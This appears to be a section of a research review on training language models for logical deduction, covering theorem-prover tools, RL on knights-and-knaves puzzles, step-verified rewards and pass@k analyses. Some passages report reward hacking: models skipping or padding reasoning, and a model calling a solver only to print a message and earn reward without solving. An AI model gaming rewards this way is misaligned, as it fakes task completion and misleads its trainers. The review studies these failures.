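Translating the whole problem into first-order logic worked very well on ProofWriter but did slightly worse than chain of thought on FOLIO, which fits He and Wang's explanation. Some of the five models, such as GPT-5 Nano, can reason before they answer, so the chain-of-thought row doesn't represent only general-purpose models.

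Canoğlu and Qara got the best results on FOLIO and ProverQA by giving the theorem prover a smaller role. The model writes a proof in English, and the prover checks each step separately. If the model's own answer is "uncertain", the prover then tries to prove the conclusion, or its opposite, from the premises and the steps that passed. Across all their datasets, this corrected 326 answers and made 19 correct answers wrong. The models had often found the right intermediate steps but stopped before reaching a conclusion.

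Accuracy on FOLIO may not measure deduction alone. In *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025) found that models using chain of thought brought in outside knowledge. On a question about Novak Djokovic, for example, a model relied on his being famous and an athlete, which the premises didn't mention. Their own prompt, which kept models to the stated rules, did worse than ordinary chain of thought on FOLIO, although it did better on three other datasets.

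### The choice of formal language

The target language affects how hard a problem is to translate. Beiser and Penz (2025), in *Making LLMs Reason?*, compared two languages for stating facts and rules and found differences in accuracy of up to 53 points. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) compared four, and first-order logic did best. The paper's explanation is that some languages are much more common than others in training data. That fits He and Wang's finding that GPT-4o made far more syntax errors in Prolog than in Python when it had no example to follow.

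The design of the formal language matters too. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.99 out of 1 when it reasoned step by step and then wrote in CPMpy, a Python library for constraints. It scored 0.72 in DIMACS, a minimal format that represents variables as numbers. Despite its reasoning training, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus produced syntactically invalid output in 28% to 72% of cases, depending on the format and prompt.

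A model may score low with a solver because it is unfamiliar with the solver's language rather than because its logic is poor. Skaisgiris and colleagues largely avoid this problem by giving the model a few functions to call, but that works only because logic puzzles use few kinds of clue.

### Having a tool and being trained to use it

Running the same model with and without a tool measures the gain from access alone. In *MathConstraint* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, run without extended thinking, solved 18.5% of a set of constraint problems on its own and 70.5% when it could run code. The gain comes from running the code, according to an experiment in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026). When two thinking models kept the full record of a program that had worked but could no longer run anything, both scored below 1%.

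Models that can run code don't always use a solver. On *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of logic problems in Chinese, six of seven models mostly wrote plain Python, typically to list the possible answers and filter them. When the models also had a logic library and its manual, the share of programs that used a solver rose by 19 to 45 percentage points. As with He and Wang's worked example, instructions in the prompt changed how the models used a tool they already had.

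Training can do the same more thoroughly. Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on examples that used solvers, then applied reinforcement learning on yes-or-no logic puzzles, with a solver helping to check the rewards. Accuracy rose from 14.1% to 97.2%. The starting figure is a poor measure of logical ability, because fewer than a fifth of the untrained model's replies contained an answer in the required format. A better baseline is the same model trained on the same puzzles with a general code tool, which reached 83.5%. Compared with that baseline, training aimed at solvers added about 14 points.

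Solver training's benefit on other problems depended on their type. On Enigmata, a varied collection of puzzles, the solver-trained model scored 59.9% and the model trained with a general tool scored 47.9%. But on the logic portion, which includes FOLIO problems and zebra puzzles and is closest to everyday deduction, the solver-trained model had no advantage, scoring 82.8% to the other model's 83.3%.

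A model trained with a solver may not use it for the deduction. Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, trained a small Qwen2.5 model on school arithmetic, with rewards mainly for correct answers. The most accurate version scored 89.9%, but it did most of its reasoning in English and used Prolog only for the last calculation. Versions that wrote proper Prolog programs scored only 62% to 74%. When Sun and Meel dropped the reward for translating the puzzle faithfully, their model sometimes just loaded the solver and printed a message, which earned the reward for a working tool call without solving anything.

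To separate the two gains, researchers would need to test a model before and after training, each time with and without the solver. Sun and Meel's main results do not include the trained model without the solver, so they can't show whether training improved the model's own logic or only its use of the solver.

A model's translation skill can also be narrow. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) trained a very small Qwen3 model to work with a solver on logic puzzles. When the clues in the training puzzles were not in ZebraLogic's style, the model solved 81.1% of new puzzles of the same kind and 10.3% of ZebraLogic puzzles. The solver was the same in both cases, so the model had learned to translate one style of clue rather than clues in general.

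## Reinforcement learning on logic puzzles

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to make a small model better at doing deduction in words, without a solver. They trained a 7-billion-weight general-purpose model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on fewer than 5,000 puzzles and reported large gains on bigger puzzles and competition mathematics.

The puzzles are set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose A says "B is a knave" and B says "We are both knights". If A were a knave, A's statement would be false, so B would be a knight. But then B's statement would be true, making A a knight, which is a contradiction. So A must be a knight and B a knave, which fits because B's statement is then false.

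A program can generate any number of these puzzles, each with exactly one solution. It sets the difficulty by varying the number of characters and the number of logical connectives, such as "and" or "if and only if", in their statements. Each extra character doubles the number of possible answers, from 4 with two characters to 256 with eight.

### From a reward to a changed model

At each training step, the model writes responses to some puzzles, with its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. A short program then scores each response by adding a format score and an answer score. The format score is 1 if the format is correct and −1 otherwise. The answer score is 2 if every character is right, −1.5 if any is wrong, and −2 if the program can't find an answer. The program doesn't check whether the reasoning is valid.

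The format score is meant to prevent shortcuts. In early runs, the model skipped the reasoning, guessed several times, or filled the reasoning space with a stock phrase. Xie and colleagues tightened the rules each time they found a new shortcut.

The update step turns these scores into changes in the model's weights. Most later studies of puzzle training use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several responses to the same puzzle, and each response gets an "advantage":

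advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight responses and two are correct. The average reward is 0.375, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes every token in the correct responses more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. To keep the model from changing too quickly, the method ignores any gain from shifting a token's probability beyond a set margin and applies a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

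If all eight responses to a puzzle earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that puzzle. Training therefore needs puzzles that the model solves only some of the time. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that all-or-nothing rewards worked best on knights-and-knaves puzzles. On a harder set that the model almost never solved completely, training with those rewards collapsed, and partial credit worked better.

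Xie and colleagues used REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO, and added GRPO's penalty. In their comparison, it was more stable than GRPO and reached higher accuracy.

### Accuracy on larger puzzles

The training puzzles had three to seven characters, so puzzles with two or eight characters were new to the model. The table gives the percentage of puzzles it solved.

| Characters | Before training | After training |
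|---|---|---|
| 2 (not in training) | 49 | 99 |
| 3 | 40 | 99 |
| 4 | 25 | 94 |
| 5 | 11 | 92 |
| 6 | 6 | 91 |
| 7 | 2 | 80 |
| 8 (not in training) | 1 | 67 |

The result on puzzles with eight characters is strong evidence that the model learned a procedure, because guessing would solve fewer than one in 200. But these puzzles have only one more character than the largest ones used in training. On the same eight-character puzzles, GPT-4o scored 11% and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 83%.

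Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, used a different kind of generated logic problem that let them set the number of successive inferences a proof needs. Models trained on longer proofs could handle longer new ones, but accuracy fell to chance at about three times the training length.

Xie and colleagues also tested for memorisation by changing one character's statement, or the order of the statements, in puzzles from the training set. A model that had memorised the solutions would fail the altered versions. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on new puzzles with little sign of memorisation, while fine-tuning on correct answers raised it only slightly and increased memorisation. They conclude that models memorise when fine-tuned and generalise when trained with reinforcement learning. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they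 fine-tuned only on the shortest correct responses the untrained model could produce. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning might do better.

During training, responses grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000, and words such as "check" and "verify" became more common. Xie and colleagues describe reflection and verification as emerging from the training, since the puzzles contain no examples of either. But they found some of this behaviour after only ten training steps, so the model probably already did this before training and did it more often as training went on.

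### Did the skill carry over to mathematics?

*Logic-RL* claims that puzzle training improved scores by 125% on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and by 38% on the easier AMC. These are relative gains, so a 125% improvement could be a rise from 4% to 9% or from 40% to 90%. Xie and colleagues plot the scores in a chart but give only the relative gains in the text.

In a close repeat of the experiment, Li and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models of the same size, one general-purpose and one base, on 5,400 knights-and-knaves puzzles. The table gives each model's reported absolute accuracy (%) before and after training.

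| Test | General-purpose, before | After | Base, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves | 10.1 | 99.1 | 17.9 | 94.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 69.0 | 73.2 | 56.4 | 68.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 82.9 | 74.4 | 70.1 | 60.4 |
| MBPP (programming) | 62.8 | 62.8 | 64.8 | 51.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 31.5 | 17.9 | 0.3 | 30.7 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the general-purpose model's 75% relative gain amounts to three more correct answers, from four to seven. The base model's result is even less certain because Li and colleagues report its score after training as 20% in one table and 10% in another, with the same prompt in both. MATH500 is more informative because it has 500 problems. The general-purpose model gained 4.2 points there, which is a real but modest improvement, and programming got worse.

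The gains also depended heavily on the prompt. The trained general-purpose model scored 73.2% on MATH500 with the prompt used in training but 1.8% with Qwen's standard prompt. A score that low probably reflects wrongly formatted answers more than lost mathematical ability. But Li and colleagues also tested the untrained models with the training prompt, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to that prompt.

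Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gain in a second replication, *LogicPuzzleRL*, which trained a model on seven kinds of puzzle, separately and together. Training on knights and knaves alone raised the model's average over seven mathematics tests from 44.5% to 45.8%. Its AIME 2024 score rose from four problems to six, its AMC score did not change, and its scores on three other tests fell slightly. Training on all seven kinds brought the average to 48.2%, which suggests that a variety of puzzles helps more than any one kind.

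For base models the gains can be much larger, but they may have little to do with logic. Yang, Wang and colleagues (*When Domains Interact*, 2026) trained the base version of Qwen3-4B on one subject at a time and tested it on MATH500. Training on knights and knaves puzzles raised its score by 24.2 points, nearly as much as mathematics (25.7), while science raised it by 20.8 and a mixed set of other puzzles by 18.2. They suggest that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics in pre-training and that training on any of these subjects could bring it out. If so, the puzzles mainly taught the model to work through a problem and finish with an answer.

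Results in the reverse direction support this. Training on mathematics raised the model's accuracy on knights-and-knaves puzzles only from 21% to 30%, and training on knights and knaves raised its accuracy on the other puzzles only from 3% to 6%.

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that the logic itself can matter. They trained Qwen3-4B, with thinking off, on their generated proofs and tested it on eight mathematics and science benchmarks. Problems containing only "if-then" rules raised the average from 49.4% to about 52%, and adding "and", "or", "not" and "for all" raised it to 60.1%. Rewards that ignored whether the answer was correct did not produce these gains, so learning the answer format can't be the whole explanation. But Qwen3-4B already has a thinking mode, and long chains of thought returned during training. Some of the improvement may come from this longer thinking,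 which switching thinking on would also have restored.

These single-attempt scores cannot show whether training let a model solve problems it could not solve before. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of *Logic-RL* in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*.

### Tests on ordinary sentences and implied meaning

Xie and colleagues tested transfer only on mathematics, so their results can't show whether the model became better at logic in ordinary language. The closest test of this in the work by Li and colleagues is ZebraLogic, whose clues are English sentences. The general-purpose model did much worse on it after knights-and-knaves training. The base model's score rose from 0.3% to 30.7% after the same training, but it rose to 31.2% after training on programming problems, so the model probably just learned to give answers that the scoring program could read.

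Other work has found some transfer between kinds of logic problem. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training a smaller Qwen2.5 model on machine-generated logic tasks improved its scores by 13.3% on pattern-recognition tasks and 9.1% on graph problems, but the test problems were also machine-generated.

In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) come closer to everyday text. They trained models on ProverQA and tested them on two other datasets. Accuracy rose from 80.9% to 94.9% on the simpler one, ProofWriter, but only from 88.9% to 90.9% on FOLIO. The FOLIO scores are consistent with a test of 51 problems, each tried three times, in which case the gain is three more correct answers out of 153.

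The models received the premises in formal notation as well as in English, so they could answer without interpreting the English. These tests therefore measure deduction more than understanding.

None of these experiments tests implicature or presupposition. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks leave out ambiguity, background knowledge and pragmatic interpretation.

Puzzle training might even discourage the enriched reading. In one of the altered puzzles in *Logic-RL*, Zoey says "Oliver is a knight or Zoey is a knight". In conversation, "or" often suggests "but not both", but the puzzle treats the statement as true even if both are knights. A model that assumed otherwise would get wrong answers and lose reward. Thousands of puzzles like this reward the literal reading, and nobody seems to have tested whether models then read more literally in conversation.

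### How a right answer can rest on an invalid step

Because the reward depends only on the format and the final answer, a model can get the full reward with bad reasoning. A response that Xie and colleagues print as an example of reflection and exploration illustrates this. In a puzzle with five characters, William says "William is a knight and Chloe is a knight." The model writes that it can't yet tell whether Chloe is a knight, then concludes that William can't be one because that would lead to a contradiction, although it hasn't found one.

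The model correctly concluded that William is a knave, but it got there by an invalid step. If William were a knight, Chloe would be a knight too. Chloe says that Lily is a knight, so Lily would also be a knight, and her statement that William is a knave would be true, which is a contradiction. The update makes the tokens of the invalid step more likely along with the rest of a correct response.

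Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, measured how often correct answers come with invalid reasoning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ProverQA with rewards for format and correct answers, much as in *Logic-RL*, and counted a response as sound only if the answer was right and every step was valid. On the hard problems, accuracy rose from 46.0% to 91.3%, but soundness rose only from 9.0% to 22.0%. The share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose from about a fifth to about a quarter.

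Chen and colleagues had removed the problems whose answer is "uncertain", so a model could often choose correctly between "true" and "false" without a complete proof. But models also reached correct answers without sound reasoning on knights and knaves puzzles, where guessing is much harder. On puzzles with eight characters, the model gave the right answer 94.3% of the time and sound reasoning 47.9% of the time.

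### Rewarding the steps

Chen and colleagues therefore rewarded the reasoning as well. In their method, PRoSFI, the model writes each step in English and adds a short formal record of the premises it used, the rule it applied and the conclusion it drew. A theorem prover then checks whether the conclusion follows from those premises. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 if every step passes and 0.3 if any step fails. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1.

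The table compares this with rewarding only the format and the answer (all figures in %). The extra problems are a harder test set that Chen and colleagues generated.

| Test | Answer reward: correct | Answer reward: sound | PRoSFI: correct | PRoSFI: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProverQA, hard | 91.3 | 22.0 | 93.0 | 76.1 |
| ProverQA, extra | 87.0 | 11.9 | 91.9 | 56.1 |
| Knights and knaves, 2 characters | 99.6 | 64.8 | 99.8 | 86.6 |
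| Knights and knaves, 8 characters | 94.3 | 47.9 | 97.4 | 80.9 |

Accuracy hardly changed on most of these tests, while soundness rose by 22 to 54 points. To measure soundness, another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the reasoning was valid. PRoSFI's numbered steps may be easier for a judge to follow and approve, so the true gap in soundness could be smaller.

Zhang and colleagues' method, PROOF-R1, checks steps more strictly. A conclusion that fails the check can't support later steps, and a step that isn't used to prove the final answer gets no credit for it. For Qwen3-8B, which already answered about 96% of the problems correctly, the share of steps that correctly applied a named logical rule rose to 94.4%, compared with 89.3% for the best competing method.

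For Qwen2.5-7B, they report 44.9% accuracy on the hard ProverQA problems and at most 40.0% for any competing method, including PRoSFI. Chen and colleagues report 93.0% for PRoSFI with the same model. Dropping the "uncertain" problems may explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. Scores can therefore be compared within each paper but not between the two.

Rewarding every valid step lets a model collect rewards by writing more steps than it needs. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) raises this problem for mathematics. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) address it in *Rewarding Novel Deductions* by rewarding only novel steps, meaning those that follow from the puzzle but not from the model's earlier steps alone. Repeating a conclusion in other words therefore earns nothing, and contradictions lose points.

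This method, SPRING, improved accuracy as well as reasoning. Ali and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 300 knights-and-knaves puzzles. The model solved 93.1% of the test puzzles with SPRING and 77.1% when they rewarded only the answer and its format. On ZebraLogic, it scored 77.9% and 70.9%, respectively. Rewarding steps may help accuracy most when training on answers alone leaves many puzzles unsolved, which would explain why Chen and colleagues saw so little change.

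The novelty reward also affects the quality of the reasoning. The thinking version of Qwen3-4B solved ZebraLogic puzzles in an average of 22 steps with the reward and 35 without it. In its failed attempts, contradictions fell from 6.8 to 0.5 per 100 steps.

These checks are only as accurate as the formal statements they use. Chen and colleagues gave the model the premises in formal notation. In SPRING, the model translates the clues itself, so a reversed clue can go undetected, as it could in the three-house puzzle, and the solver would then approve steps that are wrong for the original puzzle.

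## Whether the trained model can solve anything its base model could not

Xie and colleagues raised a model's accuracy on puzzles with eight characters from 1% to 67%. The model may have learned a new method, or it may now reliably use one it previously found once in a hundred tries. To find out which, researchers have the base model attempt each problem many times and check whether it ever succeeds.

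Researchers interpret the results differently. Yue and colleagues hold that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing skills more reliable, a view that *Primitives and Paths* (2026) calls capability amplification. Others hold that it can also produce skills the base model lacked.

### How pass@k works

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A base model that is right 5% of the time therefore has a 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%, chance of solving the problem within 64 samples.

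| Success rate per attempt | pass@1 (%) | pass@64 (%) | pass@1024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 6.2 | 64.1 |
| 1% | 1 | 47.4 | almost 100 |
| 5% | 5 | 96.2 | almost 100 |
| 50% | 50 | almost 100 | almost 100 |

Training that raised a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 5% to 50% would hardly change its pass@64. So if a trained model is well ahead of its base model at k = 1 but about equal at k = 64, the training probably made existing successes more frequent. If it is still well ahead at large k, it can solve problems that the base model practically never solves.

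Researchers don't know p, so they draw n samples for each problem and count the correct ones, c. Yue and colleagues use the standard estimator:

pass@k = the average over all problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of possible groups of k samples out of n, and the fraction is the share of those groups that contain no correct answer. With eight samples, two of them correct, there are 70 possible groups of four, and 15 contain only wrong answers. The estimate of pass@4 is therefore 55/70, or 79%. Counting every group gives a less noisy estimate than drawing four samples once.

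A score of zero does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) calculates that after 8,192 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.037%, or one in 2,700.

### Where base models catch up

Yue and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each (k = 1). As k rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and often did better. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

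The table shows how one 7-billion-parameter model changed over a single training run. The training problems came from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, and the test used 821 other problems from the same collection.

| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 (%) | Omni-MATH, pass@256 (%) | MATH500, pass@1 (%) | MATH500, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
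| After 450 training steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After reasoning training, the model's accuracy on a single attempt at Omni-MATH problems nearly tripled, but the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell by about five percentage points. Yue and colleagues conclude that, in becoming more reliable, the model lost the ability to solve some problems it could solve before.

The base model catches up with the trained models more consistently than it overtakes them. At k = 256, six models, each trained with a different reinforcement learning method, all scored slightly above the base model on MATH500, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Three of them were also slightly ahead on Omni-MATH. The MATH500 results are weak evidence either way, because the base model solves 96% of the problems, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

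The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion more directly. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems with repeated sampling, and the trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a batch of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the untrained model solved all but one of those. The untrained model for programming was a general-purpose model rather than a base model, because reinforcement learning works poorly on base models there. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's output more random to match the base model's variety, the gap at large k narrowed but did not close.

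### Lucky answers and the manual check

As k grows, a model gets more chances to reach the right answer by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would get the right answer at least once on about 64% of the problems. Models don't guess at random, but a high pass@1024 on AIME is still weak evidence that a model can solve the problems unless someone reads its solutions.

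Yue and colleagues read some responses to the school mathematics problems (GSM8K) that a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts, looking for at least one per problem with valid reasoning. They found one for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model sometimes got right when answering without reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. They found valid reasoning for five of the base model's six rarely solved problems, excluding a seventh that was ambiguous, and for four of the trained model's six.

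So most of the rare successes seem to be real, but the standard was fairly generous. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model's final method is right, but it adds the ownership figures to 1,924 instead of 2,024 and the overlaps to 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so it gets the correct answer of 73. A checker that tested each step, like the ones used in puzzle training, would have rejected this solution.

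### Distillation

Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning gave a different result on the same measure. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two descendants, one trained by reinforcement learning and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model stayed well above the base model at every k. This is their main evidence that distillation can teach a model reasoning patterns it lacked.

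The distilled model was also trained on many more worked solutions than the base model, so part of its lead may come simply from extra mathematics training. Still, when a "reasoning model" trained with both methods, such as DeepSeek-R1 or Olmo 3 Think, has an ability its base model lacks, that ability more likely came from the reasoning texts than from the rewards.

### Tasks that pre-training did not cover

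School and competition mathematics are common on the web, so a base model has seen a great deal of both. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) used models whose pre-training was completely controlled. Each had 100 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and was pre-trained only on generated arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with problems of various lengths and measured pass@128. They counted an attempt as correct only if every step and the answer were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

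On problems within the pre-training range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but left pass@128 unchanged, much as in the Qwen2.5 experiments, because the base model was already close to the maximum. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, the base model failed most attempts but occasionally succeeded. Reinforcement learning on these problems raised pass@128 on others of the same length. It also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved and which were longer than any in pre-training or reinforcement learning. The largest reported gain was 42%.

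They conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only if pre-training has left room for improvement and the training problems are hard but occasionally solvable. This would explain why Yue and colleagues found so little improvement, since their models had already covered the material in pre-training.

A second experiment varied how much pre-training data came from a rarer story setting, such as schools instead of zoos, while keeping the underlying arithmetic the same. The pre-training problems in the rarer setting used only two operations. When they made up 0.1% of the data or less, later reinforcement learning in both settings failed to transfer the skill to the rarer one. When they made up 1%, the skill transferred, even on problems with 20 operations.

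If that holds for language in general, reinforcement learning is unlikely to create a new skill in implicature. Pre-training already covers the inference from "some" to "not all" thoroughly, so later training would probably change how often a model draws it, not whether it can. But this extrapolates a long way from a tiny model trained only on arithmetic problems.

### From no successes to nearly all

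*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails, so it learns least from the problems that most need a new way of reasoning. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a way around this with programming puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a new programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions in pre-training. A typical task is to write a program that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a particular sequence of colours.

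The starting model, a general-purpose version of Qwen3 4B, solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Training that rewarded only perfect programs did not work. The next training run began by giving partial credit for each test case a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model still solved fewer than 1% of puzzles. Its accuracy then rose sharply, and the final model solved all 100 test puzzles within 128 attempts each.

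This is the clearest published case of a model going from failure to mastery. The starting score is based on at least 12,800 failed attempts, which puts the average success rate below about 0.023%. Each training step used 768 attempts, so a rate just under that limit would still produce one success every five or six steps. But training on complete solutions alone stalled, so successes were probably rarer.

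However, the starting model had already had a good deal of training after pre-training, so it was not a base model. The pure base model would probably have failed too, because the language was new, but this is unknown. The new skill was also fairly narrow. In a second set of tasks, which involved simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and combinations of skills they had practised separately, but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

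In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for the disagreement. They pre-trained a one-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved along the way. For a checkpoint trained on only 4 billion tokens, this raised single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on school mathematics from about 2% to 18%, and pass@32 also rose substantially. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They conclude that the earlier fine-tuning, rather than reinforcement learning, narrows what a model can do.

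That can't be the full explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in mathematics and still saw the narrowing. The choice of k may account for part of the difference. At k = 32, a model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts still fails it nearly three-quarters of the time, so pass@32 could rise just because rare successes had become common. The early results were also fragile. For checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some training runs did not improve at all, and the figures come from the runs that worked.

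One of their results agrees with Yue and colleagues on distillation. Fine-tuning with about 23 different solutions to each problem beat reinforcement learning at k = 8 and k = 32. Varied examples from outside the model seem to widen the range of problems it can solve more than practice on its own attempts does.

### Changing the base model without training it

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, a small intervention on the base model should recover much of the gain. Several studies from 2026 test this. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of a base model's response can bring it close to its trained counterpart.

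Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested harder problems, all 120 from AIME 2022 to 2025. They ran the base version of Qwen3 4B alongside a version they had trained with reinforcement learning, and compared the token each model ranked first at each position. The base model wrote every token except at the roughly 4% of positions where the two differed, where the researchers inserted the trained model's choice.

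| What wrote the response | Correct on one attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Same opening, plus the base model's own first choice where the two differ | 14.7 |
| Same opening, plus the trained model's first choice where the two differ | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

The trained model's habitual opening word, "Alright", recovers 35% of the gain, and taking 4% of the tokens from the trained model recovers about 90%. Simple methods did much worse. Inserting words like "Wait" by a fixed rule did not reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices. A sampling method that favours responses to which the base model already assigns high probability did not reproduce it either, adding 2 to 4 points on MATH500 and nothing consistent on AIME. That method would be the natural one to try if reinforcement learning only sharpened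 the model's preferences.

The mixed system also kept more variety. At k = 256 it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The base model can evidently do most of the writing and needs the trained model for only a small number of choices. This matches the earlier finding that a reasoning model needs to take over only at decision points. But the trained model is still consulted at every step and supplies the choices that matter, so the result doesn't show that the base model has the whole skill.

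Those few choices may explain how both sides of the debate can be partly right. Suppose a solution depends on 100 decisions, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. Its chance of getting them all right is less than one in 10^30, so no realistic k would find the solution. Raise each decision to 99% and the chance becomes 37%. The base model could already make each decision correctly, but in practice it could not produce the complete solution. On real problems the effect should be weaker, since a model can recover from mistakes and take different routes, but it should still be larger on long problems than on short ones.

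It also weakens one argument that Yue and colleagues make. They measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model, using perplexity, which averages surprise over all the tokens. The solutions had low perplexity, so they concluded that the base model could already produce them. But 100 such even-odds decisions in a text of 6,000 tokens raise the perplexity by only about 1%. The test also covered just two AIME problems.

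### A look at the model's internal features

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined a model's internal activity as it trained. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into separate features that people can often interpret, such as one that responds to arithmetic signs. They fitted one autoencoder to the starting model and all its training checkpoints together, so they could follow the same features throughout.

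Reinforcement learning substantially changed only about ten features, mostly near the model's output. The ones that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical formulas and breaks between steps. Features for the people, objects and units in a problem grew weaker. When the researchers added the strengthened features to the starting model, a general-purpose Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, without further training, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%.

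Most of that gain came from better formatting. Short training and the added features both made much less difference when answers were scored only on whether they were right, regardless of format. Training for 2,000 more steps raised this score from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training seems to add some reasoning after the model has learned the format. The model also needs certain features for arithmetic, since removing them sharply lowered its accuracy. Adding those features to the starting model recovered little of the gain, so they are not enough to produce the skill on their own.

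A further test with a mathematical Qwen2.5 model used 29 school problems that the base model got wrong with its most likely answer and the trained model got right. When sampled 64 times, the base model solved all 29, and a single random attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time. The base model could therefore already solve these problems, as the amplification view predicts for easy, familiar material.

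### Why the method fails for yes-or-no questions

All of this evidence comes from tasks with many possible answers. With few possible answers, guessing alone produces a high pass@k. On a yes-or-no question, ten random guesses include the right answer 99.9% of the time. The table shows the pass@k expected from pure guessing.

| Possible answers | Example | pass@10 (%) | pass@128 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
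| 2 | Did the speaker mean "not all"? | 99.9 | almost 100 |
| 3 | True, false or uncertain | 98.3 | almost 100 |
| 4 | Four-option multiple choice | 94.4 | almost 100 |
| 30 | A probability problem with 30 possible values | 28.8 | 98.7 |
| 256 | Eight-character knights and knaves | 3.8 | 39.4 |
| 1,000 | AIME | 1.0 | 12.0 |

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) gives a real example of the fourth row. The base model reached a perfect score with 8,192 attempts on a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers. The paper argues that such scores don't separate ability from chance.

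Tests of implicature usually ask for a yes or no, or for a choice among a few interpretations, so a base model and a trained model would both score close to 100% at any useful k, regardless of what they understood. The same is true of logic datasets like FOLIO.

One fix is to require more than one correct answer. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of tasks based on medical records, counts a problem as solved only if the model answers correctly significantly more often than it would by guessing. This rules out lucky guesses, but it doesn't help when two readings are both allowed. A model that reads "some" as "not all" on 5% of attempts and literally on the other 95% would reach 96% at pass@64 if the answer key expected "not all", and almost 100% if it expected the literal reading. Both figures correctly show that the model can produce either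 reading, but they don't measure whether it chooses sensibly between them.

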